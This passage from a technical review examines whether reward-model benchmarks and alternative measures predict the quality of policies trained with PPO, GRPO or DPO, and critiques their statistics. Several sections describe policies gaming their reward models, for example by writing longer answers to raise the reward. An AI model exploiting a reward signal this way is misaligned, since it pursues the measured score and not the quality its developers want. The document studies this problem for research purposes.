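In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already found that better reward models barely improved PPO's average result. They trained Tulu 2 13B, an older Ai2 model, with four reward models, two with 13 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. At each size, one learned only from UltraFeedback and the other from a larger mixture of datasets. All the PPO runs in the table used UltraFeedback prompts.

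| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 gain | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average of 11 tests after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The initial policy averaged 56.8, so training with any of the reward models improved it. But adding data to the 13-billion-parameter reward model raised its RewardBench score by almost 19 points and slightly lowered the trained policy's average. The policy and all four reward models came from the Tulu 2 family, so a mismatch between their base models can't explain the plateau.

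Averaging scores across tests may be part of the explanation. The policies trained with the two larger reward models differ by 6.5 points on GSM8K and 4.9 points on AlpacaEval 2, but in opposite directions, so averaging cancels much of the difference. Preference training also barely changes scores on some tests. When Ivison and colleagues trained the same policy with DPO on 14 different datasets, its factuality score stayed within about a point of where it started. Longer PPO training raised AlpacaEval scores but lowered GSM8K and IFEval scores, so the length of a run can also change which reward model looks better.

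Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint, which probably hides further differences between reward models. If one reward model improves the policy steadily and another improves it at first and then ruins it, their best checkpoints can score the same. A developer who tests many checkpoints may do well with either, but one who trains for a fixed number of steps needs the steady one.

### Reward models built on a different base

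Of the 17 reward models, the three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored highest on RewardBench 2 and in best-of-16 selection, but the policies trained on them with PPO gained only 0.4 to 2.3 points. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same model lineage as the policy.

In one fairly clean comparison, a reward model built on Tulu 3 8B SFT and trained on both preference datasets scored 68.0 on RewardBench 2, and the policy trained with it scored 60.4. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the same data and training settings, scored 72.6 and 72.1, and their policies scored 54.5 and 55.8. Changing the base model raised the benchmark score by more than 4 points and lowered the policy's score by about 5. That drop is several times larger than the differences between repeats of the same recipe.

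The two base models are also closely related, since both come from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in the training that Ai2 or Meta added afterwards. The experiment didn't include a less closely related one because the team avoided reward models that split text into tokens differently from the policy, which are hard to use with PPO.

Because of this result, the team advises developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the finished model. That means using the same training data and settings to train a reward model from the policy's own lineage. In the comparison above, the reward model trained this way scored lower on the benchmark but produced a much better policy.

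The base model may matter because the Llama-based reward models were worse at judging the answers that the policy wrote later in training. They weren't bad at judging its initial answers, as their best-of-16 results show. But ordinary overoptimisation usually raises the policy's score before lowering it, and even the best policy checkpoints trained with these reward models were barely better than the initial policy, so if overoptimisation was the cause, it started very early.

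The scale of the scores might also explain the gap. If the Llama-based reward models gave scores with a narrower spread, the same KL penalty would have held the policy back more. The team reran PPO with these reward models and a lower penalty of 0.0325, and the gap remained. But lowering the penalty to that value has the same effect on the objective as multiplying the scores by 1.5, so the rerun rules out only a modest difference in scale.

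A Llama-based reward model's bias towards Llama's own text might also have pushed the Tulu policy to write more like Llama instead of giving better answers. The team found this kind of bias to be slight, and the PPO runs don't show whether the policies exploited it.

The poor results may also come from PPO's value model, a second network that predicts the final reward while an answer is still incomplete. Developers often start it from the reward model's weights, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. If these runs did the same, changing the reward model's base also changed the value model's. GRPO has no value model, so repeating the comparison with GRPO would test this explanation.

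The experiment can't separate these explanations. It can't even establish that the mismatch is the problem, because every run started from the same policy. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct might train any policy poorly under these settings. Razin and colleagues' theorem shows that the best reward model can depend on the policy, but testing whether it does here would require training a Llama policy with both kinds of reward model and checking whether their order reverses.

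Other results suggest that a shared lineage isn't always necessary. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA trained policies built on Qwen3 8B and 14B with a reward model built on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, from an earlier generation of Qwen. One 8B policy's score rose from 70.0 to 90.1 on ArenaHard, a test in which a language model judges answers to difficult user prompts. This doesn't contradict the Tulu result, because the reward model was much larger than the policy and the team used GRPO. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, a reward model built on InternLM2 improved a Llama policy, although that policy learned with DPO from a single batch of answers.

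### Prompts the reward model hasn't seen

Malik and colleagues identify a second kind of mismatch, between the prompts used to train the reward model and those used in PPO, but their runs provide weaker evidence for it. A reward model trained only on Skywork's data produced a policy that scored 58.5, while two reward models with the same base model and settings, trained on Tulu's data, produced policies that scored 59.5 and 60.3. Another Skywork-only reward model, trained for twice as long, produced a policy that scored 57.0.

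The two datasets differ in their answers as well as their prompts. Tulu's data includes answers written by Tulu 3 8B SFT itself, so a reward model trained on it is also trained on answers in the policy's own style. A comparison that changed only the answers and kept the prompts the same would show whether the prompts or the answers matter. Adding Tulu's data to Skywork's brought the policy back to 60.4.

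Other teams have found clearer effects of unfamiliar prompts. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with the smaller UltraFeedback reward model did worse on GSM8K when PPO used mathematics prompts than when it used UltraFeedback prompts. With the 70-billion-parameter reward models, closely matched prompts could help. When PPO used prompts from GSM8K's training set, the best policy's GSM8K score rose from 46% to 62%.

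The team also trained a Llama 3 8B policy with a 70-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model. Its average score was 65.8 when PPO used UltraFeedback prompts and 58.9 when the mixture included many more mathematics and coding prompts. Its reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6. On the older Tulu 2 policy, the same change of prompts led to a drop of only 0.4 points, so unfamiliar prompts don't always lower scores this much.

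Wang and colleagues report that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made RLHF unstable or caused it to collapse, so they used only prompts from the reward model's preference data. They also removed mathematics and competitive programming prompts, whose answers a program can check more reliably in a later stage. In an early experiment, leaving mathematics prompts in lowered the policy's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by 2%.

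### Larger reward models

A larger reward model can be harder to exploit even when its benchmark score is only slightly higher. Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on the same 82,000 preference pairs, and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. RewardBench scores rose with size, but only from 92.0 to 95.2.

The largest reward model gave the best ArenaHard result after an adjustment for length and formatting. The smallest looked much better without that adjustment. The training curves show that the policy raised its reward from the 7-billion-parameter model by writing longer answers, which explains the gap. Answer lengths stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model. The largest reward model also gave about 3% higher accuracy on AIME 2025 than the smallest, but coding results differed by no more than 1%.

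Training was harder to keep stable with the smallest reward model. With a small KL penalty, it lasted 350 steps before it began to collapse. Averaging the loss over each answer first, which discourages long answers, and squeezing extreme rewards into a fixed range extended this to 950 steps. With the largest reward model, training did about as well with none of these measures as with all of them. A comparison that used the same settings for both reward models could therefore understate how well the smaller one can do.

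Wang and colleagues say that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produced poor policies, but that the one with the highest score didn't necessarily produce the best policy. They suspect that once scores pass 90, further gains matter less than whether a policy can exploit the reward model. But in their comparison of sizes, the reward model with the highest score did produce the best ArenaHard result, so their warning about top scores is based more on their wider experience than on that comparison.

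### More accurate judges, worse policies

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a gap between accuracy and training results in a setting that excludes two of the explanations above. They trained generative reward models to choose the better of two short stories. Some, called Thinking judges, reasoned before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. All the judges and policies came from the Qwen3 family, so a mismatch between model families can't explain the gap. The policies learned through online DPO, which uses only the verdict on each new pair of stories, so differences in score scale can't explain it either.

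The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of Reddit stories labeled by readers' votes. It agreed with 79% of the votes on pairs held out from training. At all five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the Thinking judges matched the gold judge's choices between human-written stories more often than the verdict-only judges did. But the verdict-only judges trained better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons, as measured by the gold judge.

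With 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at an Elo rating of 961 from the gold judge, while the policy trained with the Thinking judge peaked at 803. A gap of 158 points means that the gold judge would prefer the higher-rated policy's story about 71% of the time. By step 460, the policy trained with the Thinking judge had fallen to 501. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf Qwen3 judge that also reasoned first was higher at that step, at 542, although its judge was only 60.0% accurate, compared with 83.2% for the trained Thinking judge. Some Thinking judges saved partway through training also produced better policies than later, more accurate versions.

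The judges had learned from stories written by people, but during DPO they judged stories written by the policy, so their accuracy on human-written stories may not have carried over. Larger verdict-only judges trained better policies even when the judge was already bigger than the policy, which agrees with NVIDIA's results.

The gold judge may have favoured the verdict-only judges, however, because it may share their errors. Like them, it gave only verdicts and learned from supervised examples, while the Thinking judges learned through reinforcement learning. Raychev and colleagues repeated a small part of the comparison with a different learned judge, and the result was inconclusive.

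## Which other measurements predict training results better?

No replacement for pair accuracy has yet predicted training results reliably across tasks, reward models and training methods. The highest reported correlations, above 0.9, come from grading the reasons that generative reward models write. But that test covered only seven reward models, and the team that proposed the measurement had trained four of them. The broadest test used 14 public reward models, but only on mathematics.

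Measurements from earlier experiments have similar limits. The evidence for the weakest-category score comes from nine reward models in the Chatbot Arena experiment, and the main evidence for reward variance comes from six. Calibration error barely predicted anything in Wen and colleagues' tests. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) finds that a reward model's calibration correlates strongly but not perfectly with its benchmark accuracy, and leaves the effect of poor calibration on training to future work.

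### Lists of answers instead of pairs

The simplest change is to make each question harder by using lists of one winner and several losers instead of pairs, as RMB does. This takes little more work, because the reward model has to score only a few extra answers, and Zhou and colleagues built the lists from grades GPT-4 had already given.

The RMB paper tested its benchmark against best-of-N selection, using public reward models from many developers and four outside benchmarks: MixEval, a harder version of MixEval, Arena-Hard and AdvBench, which consists of harmful requests. RMB's ranking of the reward models matched the best-of-N results better than RewardBench's ranking did. But the paper's chart of these correlations ends at 0.6, so even the best match was moderate. The experiments didn't include training any policies.

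List scores and pair scores mostly rank reward models the same way. Across the 19 models on RMB's leaderboard, the list and pair scores for helpfulness have a correlation of 0.93. List scores can still separate models with equal pair accuracy. InternLM2-20B-Reward and Gemini 1.5 Pro both got 76.3% of the helpfulness pairs right, but InternLM2 passed 58.5% of the lists and Gemini passed 53.6%. A reward model that makes all its mistakes on a few prompts fails fewer lists than one that makes the same number of mistakes across many prompts.

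Testing reward models on lists of answers is unlikely to be enough to predict PPO results. RewardBench 2 already tests whether a reward model can pick the best of four answers, and its scores still didn't predict which of the decent reward models would train the best policy.

### Measuring overoptimisation directly

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, measure how far a reward model falls short of the gold reward as selection gets stronger. A policy generates 1,024 answers to each of 500 competition problems. From a growing number of these answers, the team selects the one the reward model scores highest and records its gold reward. They use two versions of the gold reward, the score from a strong reward model and whether the final answer is correct.

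They then fit the best-of-N curve from Gao and colleagues' experiment, $x(\alpha - \beta x)$, where $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The degree of overoptimisation is

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f$ is the curve for the gold reward, $g$ is the curve for the reward model being tested, and $k$ is the largest distance in the experiment. Both curves apparently show the gold reward of the selected answers. If the reward model selects answers as well as the gold reward does, $\gamma$ is zero.

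Suppose selecting with the gold reward raises the share of correct answers by $x(0.20 - 0.02x)$, and selecting with the reward model raises it by $x(0.20 - 0.06x)$. The reward model's gain peaks at 17 percentage points near N = 43 and falls to 13 points by N = 1,024, where the gold reward's gain is 37 points. The area between the curves is 39% of the area under the gold curve, so $\gamma$ is 0.39.

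Kim and colleagues calculated $\gamma$ for 14 public reward models. Some score a whole solution, and others, called process reward models, score each step. The policies were MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, which specialises in mathematics, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Reward models with a lower $\gamma$ gave better results in best-of-64 selection and in PPO. For PPO, $\gamma$ explained over 70% of the variation in results between reward models.

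The best-of-64 result on the same 500 problems is almost guaranteed, because $\gamma$ is itself calculated from best-of-N selection on those problems. The PPO result, in which $\gamma$ explains 70% of the variation, is more informative. It corresponds to an absolute correlation of about 0.84, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 0.95 for 14 reward models. This is stronger evidence than exists for most of the alternatives.

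Measuring $\gamma$ doesn't require training a policy, but each reward model has to score 512,000 answers. Kim and colleagues therefore looked for a small test that would predict $\gamma$.

### What a good test set looks like in mathematics

They compared 16 designs for a test set, varying the sources of the right and wrong answers and the number of answers the reward model had to compare. The table shows how much of the variation in $\gamma$ each of seven designs explained, with correct final answers as the gold reward. A value of 1 would be a perfect prediction.

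| Right answers | Wrong answers | What the test counts | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solution | GPT-4 without RLHF | One pair | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Human solution | A random model | One pair | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | A random model | One pair | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o in three styles | GPT-4o in three styles | Share of nine pairs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
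| Three random models | Three random models | Share of nine pairs | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Three random models | Three random models | Right answers must beat all wrong ones | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine random models | Right answer must beat all wrong ones | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The top row shows the design of RewardBench's maths questions, which predicted almost nothing. The human solutions average only 219 tokens because people leave out steps they do in their heads, while GPT-4's wrong answers are much longer. A reward model that favours detailed text will therefore do badly on this test even if it can tell right answers from wrong ones, and one that favours short text will do well. When GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions step by step, they averaged 407 tokens. With wrong answers from random models, this raised the explained variation for the maths policy from 0.25 to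 0.82.

Kim and colleagues advise benchmark builders to make right and wrong answers as similar as possible in everything except correctness. They also advise taking answers from many language models instead of rewriting one model's answer in several styles, as RM-Bench does. With nine pairs per problem in both cases, answers from randomly chosen models explained about twice as much variation as GPT-4o's answers in three styles. The restyled answers were also much less diverse.

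They also advise comparing several answers per problem. Going from one wrong answer to nine raised the explained variation from 0.82 to 0.94 for the maths policy and from 0.60 to 0.80 for Llama, a larger benefit than Wen and colleagues found from extra answers. Ten answers to each of 500 problems require 5,000 scores, about 1% of the number needed for $\gamma$. Another maths benchmark, RewardMATH, also compares one right solution with many wrong ones. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that RewardMATH scores correlate strongly with the results of optimised policies, while RewardBench scores correlate only weakly.

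Kim and colleagues warn against choosing a test design only because it predicts $\gamma$. The designs that predicted $\gamma$ best weren't the ones that predicted PPO results best. One design explained nearly 90% of the variation in $\gamma$ but only 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained more than 83% of the variation in PPO results. They relate this to Goodhart's law and recommend treating $\gamma$ as a useful tool instead of the end goal.

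The warning is reasonable because $\gamma$ describes best-of-N selection rather than PPO, but the numbers are weak evidence for it. Explaining 83% and 74% of the variation corresponds to correlations of 0.91 and 0.86. With 14 reward models, the difference between these correlations on Fisher's scale is smaller than the standard error of either one.

The team chose mathematics because correctness settles which answer is better. That makes the results easier to interpret, but a developer who trains on mathematics can often use a checker instead of a reward model. The recommendation matters most for open-ended tasks, where nobody has tested it this way. It's also harder to follow there, because two answers to a request for advice, for example, usually differ in many ways at once.

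### Grading the reasons as well as the verdict

A generative reward model writes out its judgement, so a developer can check whether it chose the right answer for a good reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One answer offers sympathy and practical advice in a bulleted list, while the other lectures the user about the amygdala. A reward model that prefers the sympathetic answer because bullets are easy to scan has chosen correctly, but it would also prefer an unkind answer with bullets.

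Two reward models with nearly identical accuracy prompted the team to look at reasons. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B scored within 0.6 points of each other on RewardBench 2, on PPE's human votes and on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with written comments. The team then used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse.

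Their rationale-aware score takes four steps:

1. Gemini 3 Pro, Google's language model, writes a reference explanation for each test pair. For HelpSteer3, it merges the comments of three human reviewers. RewardBench 2 and PPE have no such comments, so Gemini gets the correct label and writes a justification for it.
2. The reward model under test writes its own judgement and verdict.
3. Gemini picks out the decisive reasons in the reference explanation and checks whether the reward model named them. The result is a yes or a no. Vague praise such as "more detailed" doesn't count if the reference identifies a specific error.
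4. The final score is the share of all pairs with both a correct verdict and a yes.

The paper calls this the fidelity score. It also reports spurious correctness, which is the share of correct verdicts that got a no:

$$\text{fidelity score} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{spurious correctness})$$

On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B was right on 74.7% of pairs, but 59.0% of its correct verdicts had the wrong reasons, so its fidelity score is 30.6%. Qwen3-14B was right on 74.1% and had the wrong reasons for 40.0% of those, so its score is 44.5%.

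Lai and colleagues trained the same Qwen3-8B policy with several reward models and averaged the results of eight tests in mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and chat. The first two columns of correlations are theirs, and the last two are recalculated without RRM-32B.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Fidelity score | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity score, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
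| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE votes | 0.220 | 0.963 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The published figures match a set of seven reward models: two untrained Qwen3 models, four that the team trained from them, and RRM-32B. The large gap between accuracy and the fidelity score on HelpSteer3 depends mostly on RRM-32B, the model that led the team to study reasons. Without it, the correlation for accuracy rises from 0.366 to 0.81. Even with all seven models, the 95% intervals for accuracy (−0.53 to 0.88) and the fidelity score (0.68 to 0.99) overlap.

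The team itself trained the two reward models that produced the best policies. Its training method, also called R-Align, gives a reward only when both the verdict and the reasons are right, as checked by the open model GPT-OSS-120B, so it optimizes directly for what the fidelity score measures. The two reward models had the highest fidelity scores at their sizes, and the policies trained with them averaged 59.7 and 61.7, against 53.9 for the untrained policy. These results are good evidence for the training method, but weaker evidence that the score can rank reward models that other people have trained in other ways.

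The remaining comparisons are mixed. When the team trained Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5% and its fidelity score fell from 44.5% to 40.1%. The policy's average rose only slightly, from 59.1 to 59.4, in line with the change in accuracy rather than fidelity.

The gains were also limited to three tests, all of chat or conversation. The best policy beat the untrained one by 33.7 points on Arena-Hard, 19.8 on WildBench and 12.8 on MultiChallenge, but did slightly worse on the other five tests. These results show no benefit for mathematics or code.

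Gemini's role raises further doubts, because it both writes the reference explanations and judges whether other explanations match them. It has the lowest rate of spurious correctness of any model tested, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3, which may be partly because it more readily accepts arguments like its own. On PPE, its verdicts agree with only 62.7% of the human votes, so for over a third of the pairs its reference explanation justifies a choice it would not have made. A reward model gets credit on those pairs only if it gives the same justification.

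Human annotators checked 53 of Gemini's decisions about whether reasons matched, all for correct verdicts that Qwen3-14B gave on HelpSteer3. They largely agreed with Gemini, with an F1 score (which balances missed matches against false ones) of 0.90. But HelpSteer3's reference explanations come from human comments, so the check doesn't cover the explanations that Gemini generated from a label.

A reward model's written reasons may not be the real basis for its verdict. During PPO, the policy gets +1 if the reward model prefers its answer to a reference answer and −1 otherwise, with a limit on length. The policy never receives the reasons, so they can predict training results only to the extent that they reveal what the verdicts depend on.

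Lai and colleagues say that models that reason at length before judging have sounder reasons. This holds for the GPT-5, Claude and small Qwen models they tested, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse on all three benchmarks when it reasoned first. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, judges that reasoned first also trained worse policies than judges that gave only a verdict. Nobody has calculated fidelity scores for those judges. Doing so would be a useful test of the measurement, because the people who proposed it had no part in training the judges.

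The score takes more compute than accuracy because every test pair needs a written judgement and a second call to a large language model. It also can't be used on a reward model that outputs only a number.

### Benchmarks built for one kind of use

Another approach keeps pair accuracy but changes the pairs to suit a particular use. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Personalized RewardBench*, which tests whether reward models pick the answer that suits an individual user. Its 2,830 questions come from real users, each with a list of points that the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covers these points and another that avoids them. Human annotators gave both kinds of answer average scores between 4.3 and 5 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. On the user's own criteria, however, the answers that covered the points averaged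 nearly 5 and the others about 1.5.

The team tested the benchmark against both best-of-16 selection and PPO, which few benchmark builders do. They used six public reward models, three from Skywork and three from the InternLM2 family. The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, and a larger Qwen model judged its answers against each user's criteria.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
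|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The untrained policy scored 0.136 on the same scale. The benchmark correctly identified the best reward model for both best-of-16 and PPO, but the one it ranked last came second in both. The Spearman correlations are only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, and with six reward models a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Two older sets of personalised preferences had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14.

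Ma and colleagues nevertheless call their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy. They put more weight on normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure from search engines that counts the top of a ranking most heavily. The benchmark's NDCG was 0.92 for best-of-16 and 0.93 for PPO. But with six models and the paper's formula, any ranking that puts the right model first scores at least 0.90, even if it lists the other five in reverse order. A random ranking puts the right model first one time in six.

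The paper also argues that its rankings are statistically robust because each accuracy figure is based on about a thousand pairs. That many pairs make each figure precise, but they provide little evidence about whether accuracy would predict the training results of a seventh reward model. PPO's results were also erratic, perhaps because the team used no KL penalty. The policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and 0.02 on questions about society.

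In *PRMB*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for a narrower use, counselling based on cognitive behavioural therapy. It covers 118 cases of six sessions each. The chosen answer is what the counsellor said in the source material, and the rejected answers come from language models told to include a subtle fault, such as judging the client. In a sample of 200 pairs, three licensed practitioners preferred the chosen answer 86%, 92% and 94% of the time.

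PRMB's ranking of reward models had a Spearman correlation of 0.700 with their results in best-of-16 selection, compared with 0.633 for RewardBench 2's ranking. The team concludes that PRMB predicts results for counselling more reliably, partly because its correlation is significant at the 5% level (p ≈ 0.036) and RewardBench 2's is not (p ≈ 0.067). But this doesn't show that the difference between the two correlations is significant.

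The p-values match a test of nine reward models, which makes it easy to see how small the gap is. If $d_i$ is the difference between a reward model's two ranks, the Spearman correlation for nine models is

$$\rho_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{9\,(9^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{120}$$

The sum is therefore 36 for PRMB and 44 for RewardBench 2. Swapping two neighbours in a benchmark's ranking changes the sum by twice the difference between their ranks in the best-of-16 results, so one swap can close the gap of 8 if the two are four places apart in those results. A slightly different set of test questions could easily cause such a swap.

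The choice of outcome probably helps PRMB too. The team graded each selected answer with BERTScore, which here measured its similarity to a counsellor's reply. PRMB's chosen answers are also counsellors' replies, so a reward model that favours counsellors' phrasing does well on both PRMB and the outcome. The paper acknowledges that BERTScore doesn't fully capture whether an answer is therapeutically appropriate. The team didn't train a policy on any of these reward models, so the result isn't evidence about PPO.

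### Distances between reward functions

Theorists have also defined distances between two reward functions that bound the policy regret one can cause when it replaces the other. One of these, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), comes from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2021), which Wen and colleagues cite. EPIC ignores differences between rewards that can't affect which policy is best. When a language model gets one reward for a whole answer, the two such differences are a positive scale factor applied to every reward and an added amount that depends only on the prompt.

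In that setting, the calculation is short. For each prompt, subtract the average reward over a chosen distribution of answers. Then find the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over many prompts and answers. The distance is

$$d_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

It is 0 if the rewards are equivalent and 1 if they are exact opposites. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent normal noise, with the same amount of each on every prompt, the earlier formula for accuracy gives

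$$d_{\text{EPIC}} = \sin\!\left(\frac{\pi\,(1 - \text{accuracy})}{2}\right)$$

In this simple case, a reward model with 75% pair accuracy is at a distance of 0.38 from the gold reward, and the distance contains the same information as pair accuracy.

EPIC distance and pair accuracy can differ when the size of the score gaps varies between prompts. Razin and colleagues' artificial reward model, which shrinks the gold scores on half the prompts, is 100% accurate. If gold rewards vary equally on every prompt, its correlation with the gold reward is about 0.71 and its EPIC distance is 0.38, the same as for the noisy reward model with 75% accuracy. EPIC distance therefore reflects a flaw that slows training but does not affect pair accuracy. But if the scores shrank on all the prompts, the distance would be zero, even though a policy with a fixed KL penalty would barely move.

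A small EPIC distance limits the regret of the policy that is best under the proxy reward. The limit gets weaker as that policy concentrates on answers that were rare in the comparison, for the same reason that a low average error doesn't protect against PPO. Standardised reward comparison (STARC), a later family of distances, gives a guarantee in both directions. It makes similar adjustments, rescales both rewards to a standard size and measures how far apart they are. Call the worst-case regret the most gold reward that a policy can lose by changing in a way that doesn't lower its proxy reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. Then

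$$L \cdot d_{\text{STARC}} \;\le\; \text{worst-case regret} \;\le\; U \cdot d_{\text{STARC}}$$

where $L$ and $U$ are positive constants that depend on the task but not on the two rewards. A small distance rules out a large loss, and a large distance means that some way of improving the proxy reward does real damage. Pair accuracy on a fixed test set offers neither guarantee.

The guarantee has to cover every answer that a policy could learn to write. For a single prompt, suppose $\hat r$ and $\hat r^*$ are the proxy and gold rewards after adjustment and rescaling, and $s$ is the factor that turns $\hat r^*$ back into gold reward. The policy that is best under the proxy then has

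$$\text{policy regret} \;\le\; 2s \max_y \big|\hat r(y) - \hat r^*(y)\big|$$

In a small grid world, a researcher can calculate that maximum by checking every state and action. A language model can give far too many answers to check them all, and a sample would probably miss rare answers that the reward model badly overrates.

Both distances also require a gold reward score for each answer, but people supply comparisons between answers. A developer could fit scores to the comparisons, but that would produce another learned reward model with its own errors. And a developer who could calculate the gold reward for any answer would train on it directly. Experiments that use a large reward model as the gold reward can estimate only the distances to that model.

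A developer can measure the distance between two learned reward models without human labels. If the models are very close on answers from the policy at several stages of training, they will probably train similar policies, and the developer may be able to skip one of the training runs. The distance can't show which of two very different reward models is better.

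## How should an end-to-end comparison of reward models be run?

An end-to-end comparison trains the same initial policy with each of several reward models and then evaluates the resulting policies. A developer who only wants the best reward model for one product can compare the few candidates available. It takes many more reward models to test whether a measurement that needs little compute, such as accuracy, predicts the results, because each reward model adds only one data point to the correlation.

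*EnGRICH* (2026) describes a simple end-to-end comparison of four reward models. All the runs started from the same policy, used the same questions and settings, and lasted 100 steps of GRPO. The questions came from a preference dataset, but the team didn't use its answers or labels. They tested the policies on three benchmarks, with evaluators independent of the reward models. Only the reward model differed between runs, so it must have caused any gap between the policies larger than chance would produce, at least under those settings.

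### Choosing the reward models

The comparison should include reward models with similar accuracy but different sizes, base models, training data or score spreads. If the more accurate reward models are also larger and come from a different base model, any of these differences could explain why the policies trained with them are better. Public reward models rarely fit this design, but training new ones takes fairly little compute. Malik and colleagues used 64 GPU-hours for each pass over the data with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, compared with 768 for a PPO run.

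Very bad reward models can largely determine the correlation, as the three deliberately bad ones did in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs. A developer choosing between decent reward models needs the correlation among decent ones, so the team should decide before training which models belong in the main analysis. Several versions of one developer's reward model also provide less information than the same number of unrelated models.

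### One recipe for all, or tuning for each

A comparison can use the same training recipe for every reward model, which tests how well each works without its own tuning, or tune the recipe for each one, which tests how good a policy it can produce. The results can differ because some reward models need more careful tuning.

With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the measures that Wang and colleagues used to stabilise training raised the best policy's ArenaHard score from 46.6 to 50.8. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, the policy scored 90.0 when they used these measures and a KL penalty, and 91.0 without any of them. The two tests started from different policies, though, so reward model size may not be the only reason training needed less stabilising in the second.

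A single training setting can matter more than the choice of reward model. Raychev and colleagues trained policies with the same verdict-only judge at five strengths of the DPO penalty $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the policy's peak Elo rating from 357 to 1122. Replacing a Thinking judge with a verdict-only one raised the peak by only 135 points when judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters.

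If a team tunes the training settings for each reward model, it should give each one the same number of attempts, or the one with the most attempts has an advantage. The team must also decide whether to put all the scores on a common scale. Without a common scale, the same KL penalty restrains some policies more than others. Using the raw scores is a fair test if the developer plans to train with them, but a poor way to compare how well the reward models tell good responses from bad ones.

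### Equal steps, equal KL divergence or best checkpoint

The ranking can also depend on when the team compares the policies. At step 450, Raychev and colleagues' policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge led the one trained with the off-the-shelf judge by 577 to 414. Ten steps later it was behind, although its peak was much higher than the other policy's. Comparing policies at equal steps suits a developer who will train for a fixed time, but averaging several neighbouring checkpoints makes the result less sensitive to the exact step chosen.

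Comparing policies at equal KL divergence shows how much each one improved for a given amount of change. This can reverse a ranking made at equal steps, as it did for some of Razin and colleagues' reward models. Raychev and colleagues avoided drawing conclusions about quality at a given KL divergence because they had only processed KL values. Some were smoothed, and some were negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. Saving the raw value with every checkpoint prevents this problem.

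The best checkpoint shows what a reward model can achieve if the developer knows when to stop training. But picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates quality. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores contain independent noise with standard deviation $s$, the highest score will be about $1.5s$ too high on average. With 47 checkpoints, the number in most of Raychev and colleagues' runs, it would be about $2.2s$ too high. The noise in neighbouring checkpoints is probably correlated, which would make the real bias smaller. A team can avoid this bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another.

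### How much of a gap is noise?

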